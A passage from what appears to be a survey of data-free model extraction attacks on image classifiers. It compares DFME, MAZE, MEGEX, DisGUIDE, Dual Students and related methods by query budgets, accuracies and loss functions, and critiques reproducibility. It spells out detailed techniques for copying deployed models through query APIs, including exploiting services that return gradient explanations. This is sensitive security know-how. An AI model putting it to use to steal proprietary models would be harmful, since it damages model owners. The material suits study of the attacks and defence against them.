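Truong and colleagues found that one direction was enough even on CIFAR-10. They recorded how many queries DFME needed to bring the substitute to 85% accuracy. The last column of the table divides that number by the number of queries used in each round.

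| Directions ($m$) | Share of queries that trains the substitute | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million | about 5,600 |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million | about 4,350 |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million | about 5,800 |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million | about 3,850 |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million | about 4,900 |

Using ten directions instead of one reduced the number of rounds by about an eighth, but each round used more than twice as many queries. The figures are too irregular to identify a best setting. One and three directions may also have nearly tied only because of the training schedule, which cuts the learning rate (the size of the updates) for the last time halfway through the query budget. With the default budget of 20 million queries, this cut came just before both runs passed 85% accuracy, and accuracy often jumps after such a cut.

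Kariyappa and colleagues reported only "a degradation" in MAZE's accuracy with very few directions. Truong and colleagues overstate this when they write that MAZE could not learn on CIFAR-10. The two groups still disagree about how many directions are best, which may be partly because they use different optimisers. An estimate from one direction is typically about 55 times as long as the true slope, and one from ten directions about 18 times. MAZE trains its generator with plain gradient descent, whose steps grow with the length of the estimate. DFME uses Adam, which compensates for that length and averages successive estimates.

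Even an estimate from one direction always points towards a higher loss if the step is small enough, because the fraction in the formula is negative when the loss falls along $u$ and reverses the direction. To test how much this matters, Truong and colleagues reversed the sign of the estimate at random half the time. The substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then never rose above 20%, compared with 88.1% for the normal attack. Random signs make the estimates cancel out on average, so the generator's updates have no consistent direction. When the signs are correct, the noise cancels out over many images and rounds while the small useful component adds up, which is probably why such poor estimates suffice.

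Truong and colleagues suggest another reason to begin with slope estimates that use few directions. An untrained substitute gives the generator little useful information, so estimating the slope accurately early in the attack would waste effort. They propose first training a rough substitute on borrowed images, then improving it with generated ones. The same reasoning would support using more directions as the substitute improves, but their experiments kept the number fixed within each run.

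### The dispute over MAZE's results

Kariyappa and colleagues tested MAZE on four victims. They compared it with querying the same victims with borrowed images and with random noise.

| Victim's task | Victim | MAZE (queries) | Borrowed images (source) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 81.9% (5 million) | 47.26% (MNIST) | 62.91% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 93.85% (5 million) | 92.77% (CIFAR-10) | 51.86% |
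| GTSRB | 97.43% | 88.31% (30 million) | 89.86% (CIFAR-10) | 38.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% (30 million) | 82.56% (CIFAR-100) | 10.17% |

MAZE's normalised accuracy ranges from 0.90 to 0.99, but its advantage over borrowed images is hard to judge. The borrowed sets contain only tens of thousands of images, so MAZE used roughly a hundred times as many queries or more. The result for borrowed CIFAR-100 images also looks low, because Truong and colleagues used the same images to obtain a copy with 93.5% accuracy. A better-trained baseline might have beaten MAZE on CIFAR-10 as well as on traffic signs.

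The more serious doubt is that Truong and colleagues could not reproduce the 89.85% figure. They rebuilt the attack from its written description because the MAZE team declined to share the code.

| | Kariyappa and colleagues | Rebuilt by Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 victim | ResNet-20, 92.26% | ResNet-34, 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 queries | 30 million | 20 million |
| CIFAR-10 copy | 89.85% | 45.6% |
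| SVHN victim | ResNet-20, 95.25% | ResNet-34, 96.2% |
| SVHN queries | 5 million | 2 million |
| SVHN copy | 93.85% | 91.1% |

The smaller budget explains part of the gap. Kariyappa and colleagues tested several budgets and found that MAZE needed 30 million queries to reach a normalised accuracy of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, so their run with 20 million must have stayed below about 83%. That still leaves a difference of up to 37 points. A gross programming error is unlikely, because the rebuilt attack came within three points of the original on SVHN with fewer than half the queries. A more likely cause is a setting that matters only on CIFAR-10, the harder task, which both groups' results suggest is the more sensitive of the two.

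The later version of the MAZE paper links to public code, so anyone could now run it against the same victim as DFME. The low figure for MAZE can seem better established than it is because it reappears in later comparisons. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal et al., 2022) lists 45.60% for MAZE and 88.10% for DFME. Both numbers exactly match those from Truong and colleagues, so they were almost certainly copied and are not a second test of MAZE.

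Independent groups have rerun DFME, with mixed results. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, built on DFME's released code and copied its settings, but their five runs on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries averaged 80.6% accuracy, well below the published 88.1%. In a few runs the substitute did not learn at all. They restarted any run still below 40% after 10 million queries, so the average leaves out failures that a real attacker would have had to pay for. Without labelled test images, an attacker might not even notice such a failure.

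Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, came closer, with 86.9% against a victim of 93.0%. That is a normalised accuracy of 0.93, slightly above the original 0.92. They also changed the substitute's architecture while keeping everything else the same:

| Substitute | Accuracy of the DFME copy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 88.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.9% |
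| DenseNet-121 | 86.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.9% |
| WideResNet-32 | 77.7% |
| VGG-16 | 69.9% |

The spread of 18 points is larger than many of the differences between competing attacks. Size alone does not explain it, because VGG-16 has by far the most parameters and did worst. MAZE's substitute was a 22-layer WideResNet, which is related to the architecture that did second worst here. Comparisons between MAZE and DFME therefore mean little unless both attacks use the same victim and substitute. Other groups have now reasonably supported DFME's result on CIFAR-10, although there is some doubt about how reliably a single run succeeds. MAZE's result depends on experiments by the group that proposed it.

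### Victims that return their gradients

Some services explain their predictions, and these explanations can include the gradients that the attacker lacks. One common method, Vanilla Gradient, returns $\nabla_x V_i$ to show which pixels most affected the output. Miura and colleagues point out that Google Cloud offers gradient-based explanations. Their attack, MEGEX, applies DFME to a victim that returns the Vanilla Gradient for every class along with its probabilities. For CIFAR-10, each query returns ten gradients of 3,072 numbers each.

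The attacker puts these lists into the formula for $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ at the start of this section and obtains the exact slope. For the $\ell_1$ loss, the attacker must first convert the slopes of the probabilities into slopes of the recovered logits $v_i^*$:

$$\nabla_x v_i^* = \frac{\nabla_x V_i}{V_i} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^K \frac{\nabla_x V_j}{V_j}$$

The formula printed in the paper has $\nabla_x V_i$ in the last fraction where $\nabla_x V_j$ belongs, presumably a slip in the write-up.

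MEGEX needs no altered images, so a round uses $B(N_G + N_C)$ queries. With one generator update and five substitute updates per round, it uses 6/7 as many queries as DFME and 3/8 as many as MAZE for the same batch size. Miura and colleagues obtained the following averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, using the $\ell_1$ loss against a victim with 95.5% accuracy.

| Queries | MEGEX | DFME |
|---|---|---|
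| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

Saving a seventh of the queries cannot explain gaps this large. After 10 million queries, MEGEX had trained its substitute on about 8 million images and was already well ahead of where DFME was after 20 million queries and 14 million images. The exact slopes must have led to better images. MEGEX is four points ahead even of the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues published for DFME.

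This seems to conflict with the finding that true gradients added only 3.8 points to MAZE. The loss may explain the difference, because MAZE uses KL. When Miura and colleagues trained with KL, MEGEX and DFME both ended at 72.1% on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to KL's vanishing gradients. If they are right, estimation errors matter most when the loss gives the generator a useful gradient. The task matters too. On SVHN, both attacks reached 92.5% with the $\ell_1$ loss, and both were already at about 92% after half a million queries.

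A review of attacks that exploit explanations, *SoK* (2026), gives slightly different figures for MEGEX: 91.61% with 20 million queries and 81.13% with 2.5 million. A rerun of DFME needed 20 million queries to reach 81.13%. These figures support the same conclusion, that an attacker needs far fewer queries to copy a model when the service publishes its gradients. For a linear model, a single query that returns the gradient reveals the weights directly.

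Many explanations contain less than a full set of gradients. Miura and colleagues left open whether MEGEX would work with SmoothGrad, which averages away noise in the gradients, or Integrated Gradients, which adds them up along a path between two images. *SoK* describes a later data-free attack that uses cruder explanations, such as Grad-CAM (a coarse map of the image regions that mattered) and LIME (a simple model fitted to the victim's answers on altered copies of an image). This attack adds a loss on the explanations during training, and it outperformed DFME on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Simple distortions of the explanations changed its accuracy by at most 0.65 points, so slightly blurring an explanation is unlikely to protect a model.

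### Estimating slopes without a generator

The attacker could also use estimated slopes to improve images one by one, without training a generator. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) starts each image as a smooth colour gradient and changes it until the victim assigns it to a chosen class with probability 0.999. The images do not depend on the substitute, because the method does not search for disagreement between the substitute and the victim. Each step uses eight random directions, and an image may take up to 2,000 steps.

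To search more efficiently with only eight directions, they draw each one as a 4 × 4 colour pattern and enlarge it to 32 × 32 pixels. This reduces the search from 3,072 dimensions to 48, but it ignores fine detail. Once the victim's probability for the chosen class reaches 0.5, they switch to 8 × 8 patterns, which have 192 dimensions. The same method might help a generator-based attack, but neither MAZE nor DFME uses it.

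On CIFAR-10, a substitute trained with 40,000 finished images reached 87.97% accuracy, compared with 95.31% for its ResNet-34 victim. Making the images took 36 million queries, or about 900 per image. Training took another 8 million, because Mukherjee and colleagues altered every image afresh in each of 200 passes and queried the victim on each altered version. Stopping at a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.999 more than halved the number of queries needed to make the images but lowered the substitute's accuracy to 82.45%. With 200,000 images, the substitute reached 91.32%, but making the images alone took 161 million queries.

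Mukherjee and colleagues do not compare their method with MAZE or DFME, but it needed more than twice as many queries as DFME's published run to reach about the same accuracy. This is probably because each image starts from scratch, and what the attacker learns about the victim's gradients while improving one image does not help with the next. A generator stores this information in its parameters, so every estimate can improve all later images. The number of queries also varied greatly with the victim. Making the same number of images for an AlexNet, an older type of network, took 192 million queries.

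Estimating the victim's gradients uses queries that could have trained the substitute. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) consider these extra queries impractical. They describe how later attacks avoid them by training the generator on the substitute's gradients, which the attacker can compute without querying the victim.

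## Using substitutes to stand in for the victim

Training the generator on the substitute's gradients saves queries when the victim returns soft labels. If the victim returns only hard labels, the attacker has little choice but to train this way, because MAZE and DFME estimate the victim's gradients from tiny changes in its probabilities, which hard labels don't reveal. Rosenthal and colleagues describe returning only the top class as a simple defence against such attacks, since it doesn't reduce the service's accuracy.

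### What a hard label hides

Suppose a victim gives an image a probability of 0.7012 for "cat", and changing the image by a step of 0.001 raises this to 0.7013. With soft labels, dividing the difference by the step size gives an estimate of the slope. With hard labels, the victim returns "cat" both times, so the estimate is zero. The label changes only if the step crosses a decision boundary, which such a small step rarely does. If it does, the output for "cat" drops from 1 to 0 and the estimate becomes −1,000, which is almost unrelated to the true slope.

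The loss still changes slightly between the two queries, because the substitute gives different probabilities for the two images. Away from the decision boundary, the attacker is therefore using queries to get a noisy estimate of the substitute's own slope, which backpropagation would compute exactly without querying the victim.

Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, ran DFME with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 68.4% with the better of the two losses they tried, and to 56.4% with the other. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 85.2% to 48.9%, but on SVHN only from 95.3% to 93.9%.

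Part of this loss comes from using hard labels. Hong, Huang and Chen (2022) note in *MEGA* that once the substitute picks the right class, a hard label provides little further information, whereas a soft label still corrects the probabilities of all the other classes. Better generator training cannot restore that information.

When the victim returns soft labels, DFME uses two sevenths of its queries to train the generator. Training the generator without the victim frees those queries and lets the attacker update the generator as often as computing time allows.

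### An expensive way to recover soft labels

Hard labels do not destroy the information in the victim's probabilities, but they make it expensive to get. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, recovered some of it by measuring how far an image lies from the victim's decision boundaries. The data-free version of the method, ZSDB3KD, has no generator network and improves noise images one at a time:

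1. The attacker takes a noise image that the victim puts in one class and other noise images that it puts elsewhere. Repeatedly halving the line between two such images locates a point on the boundary.
2. At that point, the attacker tries many tiny random steps and records on which side of the boundary each one lands. Adding up the steps, with a minus sign for those on one side, gives an estimate of the direction in which the boundary faces.
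3. The attacker uses this direction to move along the boundary to the point nearest the original image.
4. The attacker pushes the image away from that point and repeats the process, up to 100 times for CIFAR-10.

Tiny steps are useful here because they start on the boundary, where about half of them change the label. Wang pushes the images away from the boundary, assuming that a victim's training images lie further from its boundaries than noise does.

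The attacker then turns the distances into soft labels. If the victim puts an image in class $m$, and $r_n$ is the distance to the boundary with class $n$, Wang sets the logits to

$$a_m = \frac{1}{R}, \qquad a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{R^2} \;\; (n \neq m), \qquad R = \sum_{i \neq m} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose an image of a cat lies at distance 1 from the boundary with "dog" and at distance 4 from the boundary with "truck". Then $R = 1.25$, and the logits are 0.80 for cat, 0.64 for dog and 0.16 for truck. With Wang's temperature of 0.3, softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.59, 0.34 and 0.07. Dog, the nearer class, gets a higher probability than truck, as it would in a real soft label.

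These labels work well when the attacker has the real training images. On CIFAR-10, a small student trained with them reached 78.3% accuracy, slightly above the 77.8% it reached with the victim's true probabilities. With generated images, the student reached only 59.5%, compared with 79.3% for the victim and 13.5% for a student trained on plain noise.

The method is too expensive to be a practical attack. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* puts the total at 4 billion queries, or 50,000 for each of the 80,000 images Wang made for CIFAR-10. At Amazon's listed price, the attack would cost $400,000, far more than human labels for all of CIFAR-10.

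### One substitute in the victim's place

An attacker can use fewer queries by replacing the victim with the substitute in the generator's loss. This cannot work when the loss measures disagreement between the two models, because the substitute's outputs would be compared with themselves and the disagreement would always be zero. An attack with only one substitute therefore has to train the generator towards a different goal.

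Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2022), ask the generator for images that resemble the victim's training data. They reason that the victim should assign such images to definite classes. They draw a class at random for each image and would ideally train the generator until the victim gives that answer. Since this needs the victim's gradients, they use the substitute's answer instead:

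$$\min_G \; \text{CE}\big(S(G(z)),\, \hat{y}\big) + \alpha \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the substitute gives the chosen class a high probability, and $\hat{y}$ is the random label, softened by moving a little probability to the other classes. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, uses the substitute's average probability $\bar{p}_k$ for each class over a batch. It is lowest when the batch covers all classes equally. (The paper states that its maximum corresponds to even coverage, which reverses the sign.)

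Zhang and colleagues use disagreement between the substitute and the victim only when training the substitute. They double the loss on images that the two models classify differently, which focuses training more on the substitute's mistakes. They also give extra weight to some images whose adversarial versions both models classify the same way, but checking this takes more queries.

With 60,000 queries on CIFAR-10, their substitute reached 61.9% accuracy, and 98.0% of the adversarial examples made using it fooled the victim. When they ran DFME themselves, its substitute reached 43.9% accuracy after 4 million queries. That baseline looks weak, since Beetham and colleagues report 75% for DFME after 4.9 million queries. Even so, DFME's published curves show nothing close to 61.9% after 60,000 queries.

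### Cooperation between generator and substitute

Hong and colleagues go further and have the generator make images that the substitute already finds easy. In their attack, MEGA, the generator raises the substitute's highest probability, whichever class it belongs to:

$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_z \Big[ -\log \max_k S_k(G(z)) \Big]$$

They argue that a well-trained victim is usually confident about real images, so images it is confident about should make good queries. The substitute again stands in for the victim because its gradients are available.

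Hong and colleagues call the training collaborative because both networks can lower the same loss. With hard labels, the substitute's loss on an image is $-\log S_c$, where $c$ is the class the victim predicts. This equals the generator's loss if the substitute also ranks $c$ highest. Suppose the substitute outputs $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the victim predicts class 1. Both losses are then $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$, and an image that raises the top probability to 0.9 lowers both to about 0.11. But if the victim predicts class 2, the generator would still raise the probability of class 1, and the substitute's loss of 1.20 would probably rise. They therefore train the substitute on each set of images until its loss stops falling, and only then update the generator. They also use the same set of random numbers throughout, so that the images change gradually from round to round.

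Under these conditions, the substitute's loss on the generated images provably converges. This makes training stable, but a substitute can have a low loss on easy images and still copy the victim poorly. With hard labels, the substitute reached 89.4% accuracy on MNIST, compared with the victim's 99.1%, and 52.0% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 91.2%. With soft labels, its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was slightly lower, at 48.9%.

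MEGA beat two competitive attacks in the same experiments, but the comparison is not convincing. Hong and colleagues obtained 63.1% on MNIST with DFME and soft labels, while Beetham and colleagues obtained 99.2% with 2 million queries and a larger substitute.

From the point of view of active learning, the goal of cooperative training seems backwards. When the substitute is confident, the victim's answer teaches it almost nothing unless the substitute is wrong, which should happen less often as training goes on. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* that images about which the substitute is very confident make it harder to reproduce the victim's behaviour. They design losses to place images close to the victim's boundaries and evenly among the classes. DFHL-RS, a hard-label attack described in *AI Security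 in the Foundation Model Era*, also prioritises uncertain images near the boundaries and reuses them to save queries.

### Disagreement between two substitutes

An attacker who trains two substitutes can again use disagreement to guide the generator, without querying the victim. Both substitutes learn from the same images and victim answers, so the second needs more computing time but no extra queries. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the substitutes give different answers, because at least one of them must then differ from the victim.

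Active learning has long used this idea under the name query by committee. The learner trains several models on the labels it already has, then asks for the label of an input on which they disagree. In the earlier example of a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, suppose the labels so far show that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One model might place it at 0.4 and another at 0.6. Both models agree about 0.1 and 0.9, so querying either point would be wasted, but they disagree about 0.5, so its label will show that one of them is wrong.

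In theory, the committee's members are a random sample of all the models that fit the labels, so their disagreements reflect what the labels don't determine. Two neural networks that differ mainly in their random starting weights may be much more alike than two models sampled this way. If both models had placed the threshold near 0.4, they would have agreed on how to classify 0.5, even though the labels didn't determine its class.

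A generator also differs from most committees in making its inputs instead of choosing among existing ones. A later attack, *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), combines the two approaches by generating 1,000 images at a time and sending the victim only 250, chosen to balance the classes and to favour images on which two substitutes disagree most.

### What the disagreement guarantees

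The relation between the two substitutes and the victim is an instance of the triangle inequality. For any class $i$,

$$S_{1,i} - S_{2,i} = (S_{1,i} - V_i) + (V_i - S_{2,i})$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Applying this to each class and adding up the classes gives

$$\|S_1 - S_2\|_1 \;\le\; \|S_1 - V\|_1 + \|S_2 - V\|_1$$

The left side is the disagreement, which the attacker can compute and differentiate without querying the victim. The right side is the summed error of the two substitutes, which the attacker wants the generator to find. The table shows two images for which the victim outputs $(1, 0)$.

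| $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Disagreement | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 |

For the first image, the disagreement of 1.2 guarantees a summed error of at least 1.2, and the actual error is not much higher. For the second, both substitutes make the same serious mistake, so their disagreement is zero. A generator trained with access to the victim would be rewarded more for the second image, but one trained using only the substitutes would get no reward for it.

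Beetham and colleagues write that raising the disagreement ensures that at least one substitute moves further from the victim. The inequality does not imply this, only that a high disagreement guarantees some error. If the generator replaced the second image with the first, the disagreement would rise from 0 to 1.2 while both substitutes' errors fell.

The blind spot affects only the search for images. If the generator happens to produce an image that both substitutes get wrong in the same way, the victim's answer still corrects both. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes could in theory settle on the same wrong answers, though they did not see this in their experiments. They suggest restarting with new random weights if it happens.

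### DisGUIDE

Rosenthal and colleagues' attack, DisGUIDE, trains its generator with

$$\min_G \; -\frac{1}{NK} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sd}\big(S_{1,k}(x_n),\, S_{2,k}(x_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k, \qquad x_n = G(z_n)$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the two substitutes' probabilities for class $k$, and $N$ is the number of images in a batch. The second term is the class-diversity loss, which favours batches that cover all classes. It uses the probabilities averaged over the batch and both substitutes, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100.

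Each round starts with one generator update, which needs no queries. The attacker then sends the victim one batch of 256 new images, and both substitutes train on the victim's outputs and then on three batches of stored queries. A round therefore uses 256 queries, compared with 1,792 in DFME, so the same query budget allows seven times as many generator updates.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the best earlier result they cite for the same budget.

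| Victim's task and answers | Queries | Victim | DisGUIDE, both substitutes | DisGUIDE, one substitute | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02 ± 0.25% | 93.95% | 91.24% |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93 ± 1.74% | 87.33% | 84.51% |
| CIFAR-100, soft labels | 10 million | 77.52% | 69.47 ± 0.88% | 68.84% | none |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 10 million | 77.70% | 62.04 ± 1.03% | 60.55% | 43.56% |

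The main figures come from adding up the two substitutes' probabilities. The earlier attacks produce a single model, so it is fairer to compare them with one substitute. Using only one changes the result little on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 with hard labels.

The 87.93% also depends on turning one eighth of the generated images grey, which is unrelated to disagreement. Rosenthal and colleagues took this step from the earlier hard-label attack, DFMS-HL. Without grey images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels was 85.54 ± 2.47%, which is within error of the earlier 84.51%. With soft labels and 8 million queries, grey images made almost no difference (93.36% with them and 93.25% without).

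The improvement on CIFAR-100 with hard labels is far too large for either explanation, though part of it depends on a favourable choice of models, since attacker and victim both used a ResNet-18, as in the earlier attack. DisGUIDE reached 58.72% against a ResNet-34 victim. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement, because Rosenthal and colleagues vary the replay and the grey images but keep the disagreement loss in every run.

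The method also needs enough queries for the substitutes to be useful stand-ins. In the *CaBaGE* experiments, DisGUIDE had only 250,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 victim with hard labels, and its substitutes reached about 18% accuracy. *CaBaGE* reached 26%. It keeps the two substitutes but adds more generators and a better selection of new and stored images. With 8 million queries it reached 89.28%, slightly more than DisGUIDE.

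### Dual Students

Beetham and colleagues arrived at the same idea with fewer additions. Their generator's objective, in the attack they call Dual Students, is the disagreement alone:

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z \big\| S_1(G(z)) - S_2(G(z)) \big\|_1$$

The substitutes train with the $\ell_1$ distance on soft labels and with cross-entropy on hard labels. As in DFME, each round has one generator update and five batches of new images for the substitutes. Only those five batches are sent to the victim, so a round uses 5/7 as many queries as in DFME. Dual Students reached 85% on CIFAR-10 after 6.4 million queries, while DFME needed 11.6 million. This reduction is larger than the 2/7 reduction per round, so the images must also have been better.

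To find out why, Beetham and colleagues compared gradients. They computed the direction in which the generator's images would change if the attacker had full access to the victim, and measured how far each method's direction was from it. With $g$ for the gradient with full access and $\hat{g}$ for the one that the attacker uses, the distance is

$$f(x) = \left\| \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} - \frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} \right\|_2$$

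The printed formula divides the loss, rather than the gradient, by its own size, which would make every gradient zero. The text, however, describes normalised gradients. The distance is 0 for two gradients that point the same way and about 1.41 for two at right angles. The two substitutes came closer to the true direction than DFME's forward differences did. This held for soft and hard labels, and for generated images and real CIFAR-10 photographs.

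Forward differences are easy to beat in this test. DFME's one-direction estimates are about 89 degrees from the true gradient, which gives a distance of about 1.40, so the substitutes' gradient needs only a slight resemblance to the true one to score better. DFME's errors are also random and largely cancel out, whereas an error that both substitutes share pushes the generator in the same wrong direction each time. The accuracy of the finished copies is therefore better evidence. Beetham and colleagues used 20 million queries for the two CIFAR tasks and 2 million for the others.

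| Victim's task | Victim | DFME, soft labels | Dual Students, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Dual Students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
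| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

Dual Students did better in every row, and the gain was usually larger with hard labels. These figures, too, were obtained by averaging the answers of two substitutes. The attacker does not need to know how many classes the victim has. When Beetham and colleagues withheld this number and added an output to the substitutes each time a new class appeared, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels was still 74.95%.

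Beetham and colleagues used only the more accurate of the two substitutes to make adversarial examples. They used a standard method, PGD, and allowed only very small changes to each CIFAR-10 image. With soft labels, 91% of the examples made with Dual Students fooled the victim, compared with 84% for DFME and 55% for a model trained on the victim's own data without querying the victim. With hard labels, the success rate for Dual Students fell to 62%.

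Dual Students can also use a substitute from another attack as one of its pair. Beetham and colleagues reran DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10 and obtained 79.6% with hard labels, several points below its published results. They then paired its substitute with an untrained one and continued training with Dual Students. After another 1 million queries, the original substitute had reached 85.1%. This short period of training on disagreements probably helped so much because DFMS-HL has no term for finding mistakes.

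Disagreement alone was not enough for CIFAR-100 with hard labels. Dual Students reached only 9.8% after 20 million queries, while DisGUIDE reached 58.7% after 10 million with networks of the same sizes. The number of training steps is unlikely to explain this. DisGUIDE trains its substitutes for four steps per generator update, one on a new batch and three on stored ones, while Dual Students uses five, and Beetham and colleagues found hardly any difference between four, five and six steps on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. But DisGUIDE also reuses old queries and trains its generator to cover all the classes. Beetham and colleagues attribute their difficulties on CIFAR-100 to the lack of training for class coverage, since their objective allows the generator to find all its disagreements among a few classes.

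## How the generator collapses and the substitute forgets

Training the generator and substitute against each other can fail in three ways. In mode collapse, the generator turns almost any random input into the same few patterns. In class imbalance, the victim rarely assigns generated images to some classes, so the substitute learns little about them. In forgetting, the substitute loses what it learned from earlier queries once the generator starts producing different images.

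Each failure can occur without the others. A generator that produces only one pattern per class has collapsed, even though its classes are balanced. If it produces many different frogs but little else, its output is varied but unbalanced. A substitute can forget even when every batch is varied and balanced. The attacker can spot mode collapse by looking at the images, and class imbalance by counting the victim's predictions for each class. Forgetting makes the substitute's accuracy rise and fall during the attack, but the attacker can't measure this without labelled test images.

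### Why disagreement permits collapse

The generator's objective is the average disagreement over all random inputs $z$, and an average cannot exceed the largest value it includes:

$$\mathbb{E}_z \big[ \mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)), S(G(z))\big) \big] \;\le\; \max_x \mathcal{L}\big(V(x), S(x)\big)$$

The two sides are equal if the generator maps every $z$ to the single image on which the models disagree most. A generator that ignores its input can therefore be optimal, and nothing in the objective rewards variety.

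Suppose a generator can draw stripes, with a disagreement of 1.2, or spots, with a disagreement of 1.0. An even mixture scores 1.1, so drawing only stripes is better. Once the substitute has learned the stripes, the disagreement on them might fall to 0.2, and drawing only spots becomes the best choice. Collapse in this contest is therefore usually temporary, but DFME trains its substitute on 1,280 new images per round, and if they are all nearly the same, most of those queries are wasted.

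The generator can collapse under this objective, but it doesn't always. Micaelli and Storkey's images covered the ten classes almost evenly, probably because the student took ten training steps on each batch, which quickly removed the generator's reward for repeating any one pattern.

Luo, Sandler and colleagues (2020) describe a clear case of mode collapse in *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation*. Their generator drew realistic cars for the class "automobile", but every car was red. They had access to the teacher's internal layers and, instead of rewarding disagreement, trained the generator to make images that the teacher would assign to a given class and that would produce the same average activity in those layers as real photographs. They suspect that once the generator finds an image that the teacher classifies with high confidence, the classification loss almost vanishes and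 the generator keeps producing that image. The image keeps scoring well because their teacher never changes, whereas in the contest between generator and substitute, the substitute eventually learns it.

Their remedy is to train several generators and divide the classes among them. They used it only for datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a single generator produced a student with 95.0% accuracy, practically the same as the teacher's.

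### The class-diversity loss

Several attacks counter class imbalance with the class-diversity loss, which appeared earlier as the second term in DisGUIDE's objective. It comes from Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *DeGAN*, who generated training images with the help of an open classifier. In an extraction attack, the attacker averages the substitute's predictions over a batch of $N$ images and computes the entropy of the average:

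$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_k(x_n), \qquad H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

The loss is $-H(\bar{p})$, so lowering it raises the entropy. With ten classes, the entropy has a maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, reached when the average prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1. The last column of the table gives the average entropy of the individual predictions in the batch.

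| Batch of predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of single predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All certain, spread evenly over ten classes | 2.30 | 0 |
| All certain, spread evenly over two classes | 0.69 | 0 |
| All certain, all in the same class | 0 | 0 |
| All undecided between the ten classes | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The loss pushes hardest towards the rarest classes. Its slope with respect to $\bar{p}_k$ is $\log \bar{p}_k + 1$, which is about $-1.3$ for a class with an average probability of 0.1 and $-5.9$ for one with 0.001.

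The last row of the table shows a weakness in the loss, since a batch of completely undecided predictions scores as well as a confident, perfectly balanced one. Addepalli and colleagues note that the loss balances the classes only if the predictions are confident, so they add another loss that lowers the entropy of each prediction. With equal weights, the two losses reward the difference between the two columns, which is 2.30 for the first batch and 0 for the last. Later attacks such as DisGUIDE kept only the entropy of the average. DisGUIDE's disagreement term partly makes up for this, because two completely undecided substitutes agree with each other.

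The loss also depends on the substitute's predictions, not the victim's, because the attacker needs gradients. Early in an attack, the substitute might spread a batch evenly over ten classes while the victim classifies every image as a frog. The loss would then be at its best possible value even though the queries are completely unbalanced. The loss should become a more reliable measure of balance as the substitute learns from the victim's answers.

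Even a reliable measure would not capture variety within a class. A generator that produced only one fixed image per class, such as the same red car every time, could get a perfect score. Pei and colleagues address this by also encouraging diversity among generated images of the same class.

### What balancing the classes achieves

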